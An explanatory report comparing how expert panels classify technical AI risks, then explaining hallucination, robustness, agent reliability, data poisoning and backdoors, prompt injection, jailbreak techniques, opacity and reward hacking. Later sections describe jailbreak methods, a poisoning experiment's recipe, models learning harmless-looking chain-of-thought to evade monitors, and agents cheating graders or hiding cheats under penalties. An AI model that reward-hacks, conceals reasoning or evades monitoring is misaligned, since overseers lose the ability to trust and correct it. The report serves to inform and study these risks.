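# Technical risks of AI systems and how advisory councils rank them

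## What counts as a technical risk, and which bodies rank it?

Governments that want advice on artificial intelligence (AI) usually ask a panel of experts, which usually starts by listing what could go wrong. Some of the risks on such a list are technical. AI systems may give unreliable answers, attackers may break into them, or they may pursue goals their makers never intended. The other risks are economic and social, such as lost jobs, wider inequality and power in fewer hands, and they arise once many people and firms use AI. No government can deal with every risk at once, so somebody has to decide which technical, economic and social risks get money and attention first.

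The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, describes AI systems as machine systems that work out from their inputs what predictions, content, recommendations, actions or decisions to produce. This covers both general-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots, and narrow ones that do a single job, such as scoring loan applications. Panels differ in which of the two they study, which affects the risks they list.

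### The vocabulary of risk

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. This deliberately broad definition follows the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional association. Experts break the idea of risk into parts to compare one risk with another.

A clinic that uses machine translation to talk to its patients illustrates the terms used to assess risk. Translation systems perform poorly in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports a case in which "intravenous antibiotics" came out as "intravenous insecticides". A hazard is something that could cause harm, here the system's tendency to swap one medical term for another. The risk is the possibility that a patient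 comes to harm because of it, for instance by refusing a drug that would have saved her. Likelihood is how probable that harm is over a stated period or number of uses, and it means very little without one of these. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Vulnerability describes who is exposed to the failure and how badly it would hurt them.

Some invented figures show how the parts combine. Suppose the clinic translates 10,000 instructions a year and one in 500 contains a dangerous error, for a total of 20 errors. If a bilingual nurse catches 19 of them, only one gets through, compared with all 20 at a clinic without such a nurse. The hazard and the severity of each uncaught error are the same at both clinics, but patients at the second are twenty times as likely to come to harm.

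Under ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, organisations rank their risks by impact weighted by likelihood and allocate effort in proportion to the expected harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite the standard as one reason to rank AI risks. They also cite the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which organisations must triage because their resources are finite. They caution, and clinical experience supports this, that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another.

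### Source and outcome

A technical risk is a risk whose source is the AI system itself: its design, training, capabilities, security or behaviour. Economic and social risks are usually defined by the effects of widespread AI use on work, wealth, power, public information or institutions. Two entries in the list that Slattery and colleagues compiled show the difference. Their entry on lack of robustness describes systems that fail to perform reliably when conditions vary. It mentions errors with significant consequences but doesn't specify who is harmed, and the failure could lead to a wrong diagnosis or a car crash. Their entry on inequality and employment describes job losses and lower-quality jobs. These can occur without any malfunction, and an AI system that does exactly what its buyer wanted may put more people out of work than a faulty one would.

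A technical failure can be one of the causes of a social harm, so the two kinds of risk are not separate hazards. A robustness problem may also cause no harm if nobody relies on the system.

Frameworks commonly split risks roughly this way. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026), a review of the field, identifies the division into technical and non-technical dimensions as a critical point shared by the frameworks it covers. One of these, the AI Risk Atlas, sorts risks by the stage at which they arise (input, inference or output) and puts everything else into a single non-technical class.

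Slattery and colleagues instead use two classifications together. Their Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether they do so intentionally, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Their Domain Taxonomy records the area in which the hazard or harm lies. When they sorted the risks in earlier frameworks by cause, they attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions; most of the rest were ambiguous or arose from both together. Intentional and unintentional causes each accounted for 35% of the risks. They classed 62% as arising after deployment and 13% as arising before it.

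In that scheme, a risk can count as technical even when a human causes the harm. If a criminal exploits a flaw in a model, the human causes the harm intentionally, but the risk is technical because the weakness is in the system. The Domain Taxonomy includes more than outcomes, although it is presented as a classification by effects. Its part on AI system safety consists largely of properties of systems. Its socioeconomic part includes "competitive dynamics", a race between developers that makes them more likely to release unsafe products, which is more a cause of technical failures than a result of anything. The distinction between source and outcome is useful, but published lists often mix the two.

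### The bodies that assess the risks

An advisory council is a body of appointed experts that assesses or advises but cannot make binding rules. These councils differ a good deal in who picks their members and how long the councils last.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) by consensus in August 2025 as a standing body. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, an open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, the Secretary-General recommended 40 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members share a nationality. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. They elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The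 panel writes an annual report and may add briefs on subjects of its choice. It sets no rules, enforces no standards and prescribes no policy, and the UN does not review its findings. Members aim for broad consensus, but none has to endorse every point.

The General Assembly limited the panel's mandate to non-military matters. This leaves a large gap, because the panel's assessment excludes autonomous weapons regardless of how dangerous they are.

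The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, has a different sort of panel. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second edition in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), nominate representatives to its Expert Advisory Panel. The representatives give technical feedback on the draft, but the writing team has full discretion over the content, and Bengio, who is again the Chair, has ultimate responsibility for it.

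The nominees in the UK government's July 2025 membership notice for the *International AI Safety Report* include professors, serving officials and the chief technology officer of Sony, whom Japan nominated. The notice also names a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is not among the nominating countries that Bengio and colleagues list seven months later.

Some advisory bodies disband once they have given their advice. The UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries who served in their personal capacity, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025). It advised him on policy, which the current UN panel is not allowed to do, and scanned the field for emerging risks. It concluded in 2024 with *Governing AI for Humanity*, a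 report with seven recommendations. One was to create an international scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly took up the following year.

The OECD convenes its own expert groups, with members from government, business, universities and civil society. They advise the organisation and its member governments, but their advice is not binding. They can also influence other bodies. For example, the International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) drew on OECD research for its scenarios of future AI capabilities.

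National bodies vary even more. The Dutch nominee to the Safety Report's panel came from the Netherlands' Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the government on many kinds of long-term questions. Ukraine nominated the chair of its Expert Committee on the Development of Artificial Intelligence, which deals only with AI.

China's nearest counterpart is more directly involved in making rules. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) is a cybersecurity standards committee, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls it the country's most influential AI standards body. TC260 has published three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, one each September since 2024. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the latest release, reports that TC260 organised research institutes and companies to draft it under the guidance of the Cyberspace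 Administration of China, the internet regulator. A South Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, puts the number of participating organisations at 26 and traces a route from the framework to national standards, then to industry rules and finally to company practice. A strictly advisory council has no such route for putting its work into practice.

Research surveys do a similar job without any mandate. Saeri and colleagues consulted 272 experts in late 2025, but nobody had appointed these experts and no government has to respond to them. The researchers used the Delphi method, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see each other's ratings and reasons and may revise their own. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data.

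Few of these bodies rank risks. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to score 24 risks on the same scales, and dangerous capabilities ranked highest. The UN panel and the Safety Report describe risks and weigh the evidence for each without ordering them by importance, but both choose which risks to cover. The UN panel states that it concentrates on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks and leaves others aside. The second edition of the Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition addressed. The stated reasons are that rigorous analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high and that other bodies, including the UN panel, cover the broader concerns, not that the dropped risks matter less.

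Some of the same people are involved in several of these efforts, so agreement between two of them is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. Bengio leads both international reports. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, was India's nominee to the Safety Report's panel and is a member of the UN panel. Aleksandra Korolova, another member of the UN panel, co-wrote the 272-expert study.

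### How the main lists divide the field

Not every framework sorts risks by type. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares the main frameworks and notes that NIST organises its own around four things an organisation should do (govern, map, measure and manage), while some AI companies classify risks by the capabilities of their models and set thresholds for them. Three other lists sort risks by type, each in its own way, and the UN panel arranges its report by field of study.

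The longest list is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery and colleagues started from more than 17,000 records, and after screening them and taking suggestions from experts they arrived at 74 documents that proposed a classification of AI risks. From these they extracted 1,725 risks. They sorted the risks into seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
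- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domains divide further into 24 subdomains. The average framework covered only eight of these, and coverage ran from a single subdomain to 20.

Part of the problem the researchers wanted to solve is that the same word can refer to different risks. "Privacy" may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to government surveillance, so two panels that both rank privacy high may be worried about different things.

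The Repository shows which risks earlier authors have written about, not which risks matter most. System safety and socioeconomic harm each appear in over 75% of the documents. Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, appear in 7%, perhaps only because the subject is new. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact with one another, and that nobody has yet tested whether independent users would sort new risks in the same way.

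The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues uses three categories. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliability and loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. EU law uses "systemic" differently, for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the EU's code of practice for such models lists four of these risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Safety Report classifies none of the four as systemic, placing loss of control under malfunctions and the other three under malicious use.

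The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) is organised into seven fields of study instead of a list of risks, and each field covers both benefits and dangers. The fields are: the science of AI; its applications in areas such as health and education; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and management, governance and reliability. The same risk can appear in several fields.

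TC260 classifies risks by how directly they arise from the technology. Its first framework, from 2024, separated inherent risks, which come from models and algorithms, data or the AI system, from application risks, which it divided into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added derivative risks, which are knock-on effects on society, such as those on employment. It also introduced a scale from "low" to "extremely serious". According to SESEC, a European service that follows Chinese standardisation, the grade depends on the area of application, level of intelligence and scale of use. The scale grades the use of AI in a given setting and does not rank types of risk, such as job losses and security holes, against each other. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes and adds a separate framework for managing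 the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

The table shows where five risks fall. For China, the three classes come from versions 2.0 and 3.0, and the subdivisions of the inherent class come from the first version.

| Risk | MIT AI Risk Repository (Slattery and colleagues) | International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio and colleagues) | UN report, July 2026 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | China's framework (TC260) |
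|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Malfunctions | AI science; management, governance and reliability | Inherent (models and algorithms) |
| Security of AI systems | Privacy and security | No heading of its own; attacks that use AI as a tool fall under malicious use | Security, systems and environment | Inherent (data; AI systems) |
| Misalignment | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Malfunctions, as part of loss of control | Security, systems and environment | Preventing loss of control is a general principle of version 3.0 |
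| Job loss | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Systemic risks | Economic implications | Derivative |
| Concentration of power | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | No section of its own | Mainly human rights, information and democracy; also the economic and governance domains | Related entries: an "intelligence gap"; supply cut-offs through export controls (inherent) |

Job loss is the easiest risk to classify, since all four documents treat it as economic or social. Two of the lists put misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that conflict with those of its designers or users, under the same heading as ordinary unreliability. The UN report lists it alongside data poisoning and the electricity consumption of data centres. The panel also counts bias as an alignment problem, whereas Slattery and colleagues have a separate domain for discrimination.

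The sources differ most in where they place concentration of power. The Repository has a separate entry for it, the UN report covers it in three domains, and the Safety Report has no section on it, although India's technology minister mentions it in a foreword to that report. Counting headings or pages would therefore be a poor way to judge how seriously a panel takes a risk.

The last cell of the table also shows that TC260's "inherent" is not quite the same as "technical". As OhmyNews points out, the inherent risks in version 3.0 include the loss of supplies when other countries restrict exports. That risk comes from foreign governments' trade policy, and no engineer could remove it by improving the model. The commentary also argues that Americans see AI risk as technology escaping human control, while the Chinese see it as technology escaping the order of state and society. This probably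 overstates the difference, since the Chinese framework also warns of systems that improve themselves beyond human control. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety group Concordia AI, says in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but differ over framing and priority.

### One corrupted model, three possible entries

A bank's credit-scoring model, again with invented figures, illustrates how such differences affect a single case. The bank trains the model on 100,000 past loans, of which 5% ended in default. People in one district took out 2,000 of these loans and defaulted on 100, the same 5% rate. An attacker with access to the database adds 1,000 fictitious loans from that district, all of them in default. The overall default rate rises from 5% to 5.9%, which might not alarm anyone, but the district's rate rises to 1,100 out of 3,000,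 or nearly 37%. The model learns to predict that people who live there will default, and it starts to reject applicants who would have repaid.

A security specialist would call this an attack on an AI system, which the Repository lists under privacy and security. The remedy is to control who can write to the database and to check where records come from. If most residents of the district belong to one ethnic minority, a civil rights lawyer would call it discrimination. The Repository also has an entry for systems whose accuracy depends on group membership, and the lawyer would ask the bank to compare its error rates across groups. An economist might look at the district five years later, find fewer small businesses and homeowners, and classify the case as inequality, particularly if other lenders had bought the same model. All three are right, but they classify the same chain of events at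 different points, the security specialist by its source and the lawyer and economist by successive outcomes.

Other bodies would treat the bank's case differently. The UN report puts data poisoning under security and covers discrimination in its discussion of human rights. The 2026 Safety Report excludes the case for two reasons, since a credit scorer is not a general-purpose system and the report dropped bias from its scope. A law can also classify systems by area of use instead of type of risk. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lists ten high-impact areas of use, including lending.

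The overlap makes risks harder to rank because experts can count the same loss several times or not at all. Suppose the rejected applicants lose $5 million in total. If experts rate security, discrimination and inequality separately and count the whole loss each time, the ranking includes $15 million in losses. If each expert assumes that the loss belongs under another heading, the ranking omits it. Saeri and colleagues, who took their 24 risks from the Repository, acknowledge a similar overlap between two of their own categories, because an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could plausibly count as a dangerous capability or as weapons misuse. They explain that the Repository's coders assigned each risk to the single most relevant domain. Under that rule, a coder can file the bank's case in one domain, but an expert rating "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks"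 must still decide how much of the discrimination to count.

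## How do AI systems fail, and how are they attacked?

The bank's credit-scoring model failed because an attacker had corrupted its data, but AI systems also fail when nobody attacks them. Chatbots have given lawyers court precedents that do not exist and told bereaved passengers about reduced fares that nobody offered. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats both errors as failures of reliability, which it defines as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. Almost every panel lists unreliability, usually near two other technical risks, weak security and opacity. Weak security lets outsiders deliberately make a system fail. Opacity means that even the developers cannot explain why a system produced a particular output.

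### Why fluent answers can be false

Developers build a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the probabilities it assigns to text come close to those in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, they turn the model into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that human raters like. Both stages contribute to confident errors, known as hallucinations.

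Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every training document were true. Their main example is birthdays. A person's name offers no clue to the date, so a model can only reproduce what its training data contained. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it had the date, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

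The proof links writing to sorting. Take a test that mixes true statements and plausible false ones in equal shares, and use the model as the judge: a statement counts as true if the model assigns it a probability above a fixed threshold (one divided by the number of plausible errors). Kalai and colleagues then derive a lower limit on errors in what the model writes:

writing error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid statements ÷ plausible errors) − δ

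The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. It is normally small after pretraining. The ratio is also small for birthdays, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. A model that missorts 10% of birthday statements will therefore write a false one at least roughly 20% of the time. A related result on rare facts is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

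The limit does not make errors inevitable in a finished product. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would imitate human text very poorly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger proof, by Xu and colleagues, that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. That proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know". It does not settle whether a model could withhold the answers it would get wrong.

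Post-training could teach models to output "I don't know" when they lack a reliable answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose two models take a 100-question test and both have reliable answers to 70 questions. On the other 30, the first model outputs "I don't know", while the second guesses every time and gets ten right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, the first model scores 70 and the second scores 80, despite giving 20 wrong answers. If each wrong answer also lost a point, the first would still score 70, but the second would score 60. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers because adding a few hallucination tests will make little difference while the best-known leaderboards reward guessing.

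New scoring rules might not be enough, since people reward confidence as well. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their ratings can earn more reward for inventing a plausible answer than for admitting ignorance. Raters also favour answers that agree with them. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, training on human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without improving accuracy. In another, models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions.

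Answers that flatter the user can do serious damage. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that sycophantic behaviour, in which a system reinforces what users already believe, "has been linked to several severe mental health incidents", including documented deaths. The link does not prove that the answers caused the deaths, but it is a reason to count sycophancy, as well as factual errors, as a form of unreliability.

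Some evidence suggests that models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research in which larger models assigned fairly accurate probabilities to their answers on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that models systematically overestimate how often they are right. Both could be true, because choosing among four options is a much narrower task than answering an open question, such as one about a person's career. If the signals carry over to open questions, developers could reduce hallucination considerably by changing what they reward.

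Measured error rates depend heavily on the questions asked. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, although leading models pass medical exams. Another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions, found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates in November 2025. These figures apply only to the models and questions tested, so the 19% will not carry over to newer models or to patients who phrase their questions differently. Many people are exposed to such errors. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a quarter of chatbot conversations reportedly concern health or wellness.

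### Performance outside the training conditions

A model can do well in testing but badly in use because the conditions differ. For instance, image classifiers have mislabelled pictures when the lighting or background changed. The AI Risk Repository lists this as a lack of robustness.

A test can miss a weakness when its data differ from the conditions in which the system is used. In a hypothetical example, a camera system recognises pedestrians in 99% of daytime images and 80% of night-time ones. If only 5% of the test images were taken at night, the system scores 98%. A delivery company then installs it on vans that operate in the dark half the time, and its accuracy falls to 89.5%. The system has not changed, and the developer's figure was accurate for the test images.

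Language creates a similar gap. Training data contain little text in many languages of the global South, and Bengio and colleagues report research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in these languages. The safeguards that developers add in post-training do not always carry over from English. A government that relies on an English-language evaluation may know little about how the product behaves in its citizens' languages.

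### How an agent's errors add up

A person who reads a chatbot's answer has at least a chance to notice a mistake. An AI agent acts on its own output, and each action becomes the starting point for the next. If every step succeeds with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 steps of a task succeed is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would complete about 37% of 100-step tasks without an error. To complete 90% of them without an error, it would need to be about 99.9% reliable at each step.

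The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is rarely true in real tasks. Errors may cluster in a few tasks. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on 90% of tasks and fails at one step in ten on the rest. Its average error rate per step is still 1%, but it completes 90% of the tasks. Agents may also catch their own mistakes. If an agent repairs half of them, its success rate over 100 independent steps rises from 37% to about 61%. Dependence can also lower the success rate, since an agent that has lost track of its progress will probably get the following steps wrong too. Bengio and colleagues describe agents losing track of their progress in long tasks and failing to recover from simple errors.

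Small improvements in an agent's reliability per step let it complete much longer tasks. At 99% reliability per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.5% that rises to 138 steps. This may partly explain why agents have improved so fast. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. People are also delegating longer tasks, so a lower error rate per step doesn't guarantee fewer failed tasks.

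Adding more agents is only a partial remedy. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 97% of the time. If all three run on the same model and fail on the same cases, the figure stays at 90%. Errors can also spread, for example when one agent in a literature review passes a false finding to the agent that writes the summary.

Bengio and colleagues treat several points about reliability as settled. Failures have already caused harm, including misdiagnoses and financial losses. Many kinds of failure have become less likely, and developers can reduce them further by letting a model look up documents or by training it on difficult inputs. However, no combination of methods ensures that a system is reliable enough for critical uses. The evidence on agents is much weaker, as researchers have few systematic, standardised tests of agents' reliability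 and little evidence from deployed systems about failures that spread between agents.

### Poisoned training data

The fictitious loans in the bank's database were a case of data poisoning that made the model misjudge a whole district. A more discreet attacker can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model works normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests don't detect the backdoor. Language models are vulnerable to this because developers train them on text from the public web, which almost anyone can edit or add to.

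Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned text an attacker needs as a percentage of a model's training data. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the data, larger models would be safer, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to supply more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The research team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; the AI company Anthropic; and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute.

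Researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of data. To make the models write nonsense whenever a trigger appeared, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

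The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of each model's text. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size showed rises of more than 200 by the end of training, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the tokens, the attack would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

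The number stayed roughly constant although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned data. Further experiments gave similar results. In one, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned the later training stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that the model complied when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on that attack's success.

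The findings do not show that anyone can take over a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages. The backdoors tested triggered simple behaviours, producing nonsense or switching language, and one that made an agent steal files in a specific situation might need many more examples. Models with 13 billion parameters are also small compared with those that have trillions. Further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training, and earlier studies of that question were inconclusive. Souly and colleagues also point out that defenders have an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

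The study undermines the idea that size protects a model, but it leaves the likelihood of a damaging attack almost as uncertain as before. Bengio and colleagues are similarly uncertain about tampering, their term for interference with a model's development that changes how it later behaves. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice. Some experts expect hidden objectives to become harder to detect as models grow more capable, while others think security measures will suffice.

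### Instructions hidden in the input

An attacker can also target the finished system instead of its training data. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any documents it has to read as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from other content. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in the documents. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page might contain an instruction, invisible to the user, to send the user's booking details to a stranger. The agent's developer cannot remove the instruction because someone else controls the page.

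In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get past the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Users have succeeded by putting a request in the past tense, writing in a language that is rare in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into steps that look innocent individually. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Many current models resist most of the older techniques, according to Bengio and colleagues, but attackers keep finding new ones. Developers respond with adversarial training, which shows the model known attacks and the proper responses. This requires examples of each kind of failure, so developers tend to defend against an attack only after it has been found.

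Developers' published figures on prompt injection give a rough idea of progress. Between May 2024 and August 2025, the success rate of attacks fell from one major model to the next but remained relatively high. These rates count an attack as successful if it works within ten attempts, which is sensible because a real attacker can try again. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so a developer could report either number for the same model. Developers also run or commission these tests themselves and differ a lot in how much they disclose.

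No single safeguard holds against a determined attacker, so developers combine several. A system may have a model trained to refuse harmful requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for suspicious use. Sandboxing limits what an agent can do, for instance by preventing it from posting to the internet. It works well, but it also stops the agent from doing jobs that need that access. If the developer has published a model's parameters, users can remove many of the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

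The harm from an attack depends largely on what the compromised system controls. A hijacked chatbot might produce an offensive paragraph, while a hijacked agent in a company's cyber defences could open the network to other attacks. When many organisations build on the same few models, one weakness can affect them all. Bengio and colleagues regard it as well established that attackers can get past current safeguards. They are less sure how well the safeguards work across varied real-world conditions, where evidence is limited.

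### Why developers cannot read a model's reasons

In ordinary software, a programmer can look for the line of code that caused an error, but a language model has no such line. Training adjusts billions or trillions of parameters together, and the model spreads each piece of information over many of its units, known as neurons. This lets the model represent more concepts with the same number of neurons, but makes it harder to interpret. In a simplified example, if each of 1,000 neurons stood for one concept, the model could represent 1,000 concepts, and a researcher could label them one by one. If each pair of neurons stood for a concept instead, the model could represent 499,500, but every neuron would take part in 999 of them, so no single neuron would identify a concept by itself.

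Opacity can harm people directly. An applicant rejected by a bank's model cannot contest a decision that nobody can explain, and a court may struggle to decide who is liable. Opacity also hides other faults, which is the greater danger. If engineers cannot inspect a system's reasoning, they have to judge it by its behaviour, and behavioural tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

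Testing takes many trials even under ideal conditions. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, drawn from the same conditions as real use. Even that many trials will almost certainly miss a backdoor, because they are so unlikely to include its trigger. Opacity also makes it harder to find a model that flatters its users, one that performs poorly at night, or a misaligned one that behaves well only during testing.

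Some interpretability researchers search a model's internal activity for patterns that correspond to concepts or to deception. Bengio and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which such tools helped evaluators identify harmful behaviour in a language model, and report that Anthropic began in 2025 to analyse its models' internals for signs that they were treating a situation as a test. But the techniques rest on strong simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them carelessly. As of February 2026, developers made little use of them in products, and nobody had shown that they were competitive with other ways of evaluating a model. The techniques therefore cannot yet establish that a model is free of hidden faults.

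Mathematical verification would offer firmer assurance because a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. But researchers cannot yet apply it to large models, and a proof guarantees nothing about uses that don't meet those assumptions.

Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitors can scan this text for signs of a harmful plan, which is much easier than interpreting the model's parameters and has exposed real flaws. But the text doesn't always accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, the model can learn to write harmless-looking steps without changing its behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor.

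Bengio and colleagues state that researchers currently cannot reliably explain why models produce particular outputs, and that developers cannot give the quantified assurances that engineers in mature safety-critical industries often must provide. Experts disagree considerably about whether interpretability or formal proof will eventually solve these problems.

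## How could an AI system act against human instructions or enable mass harm?

A more competent chatbot will make fewer mistakes such as inventing a court precedent, but competence makes some other failures worse. In a September 2026 brief on AI agents, the UN panel explains that when a system is misaligned, better planning and problem-solving make it more effective at pursuing a goal that conflicts with what its user intended. *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, an American news report from Common Dreams, reproduces the passage. Misalignment can arise without an attacker, and a misaligned system may still perform very well on ordinary measures of skill.

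### How training can produce the wrong goal

Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want. A company that wants an agent to write good software cannot have an engineer read every attempt, so it writes a program called a grader, which runs some tests on the code and returns a score. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The training process has no information about what the designers want beyond these scores.

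Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to raise its score in a way the designers did not intend. About a decade ago, an agent trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

Training can quickly turn rare cheating into a habit. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at difficult programming tasks. It solves the task honestly in 20 attempts, copies the answer from a file it had no permission to open in 5, and fails in the other 975. The grader rewards 25 attempts, and a fifth of them are cheats. If the tasks are harder, and the agent still cheats 5 times but succeeds honestly only twice, cheats make up 5 of the 7 rewarded attempts, or 71%. If a task has no solution, every rewarded attempt is a cheat.

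Developers can penalise the cheats they catch. Say that a pass earns one point, an honest attempt passes with probability *p*, the grader detects a cheat with probability *d*, and a detected cheat costs *k* points. If undetected cheats always pass, cheating earns more on average when

(1 − *d*) − *dk* > *p*

With *p* = 0.05, *d* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the left side is zero and honest work earns slightly more. But a subtler cheat that the grader detects only 10% of the time earns 0.8 points on average, sixteen times as much as honesty. Training strengthens whatever has earned more, without the model doing this calculation, so a penalty can teach concealment instead of honesty. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes models that sometimes responded to penalties by learning to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. The piece reproduces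 lectures by Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback.

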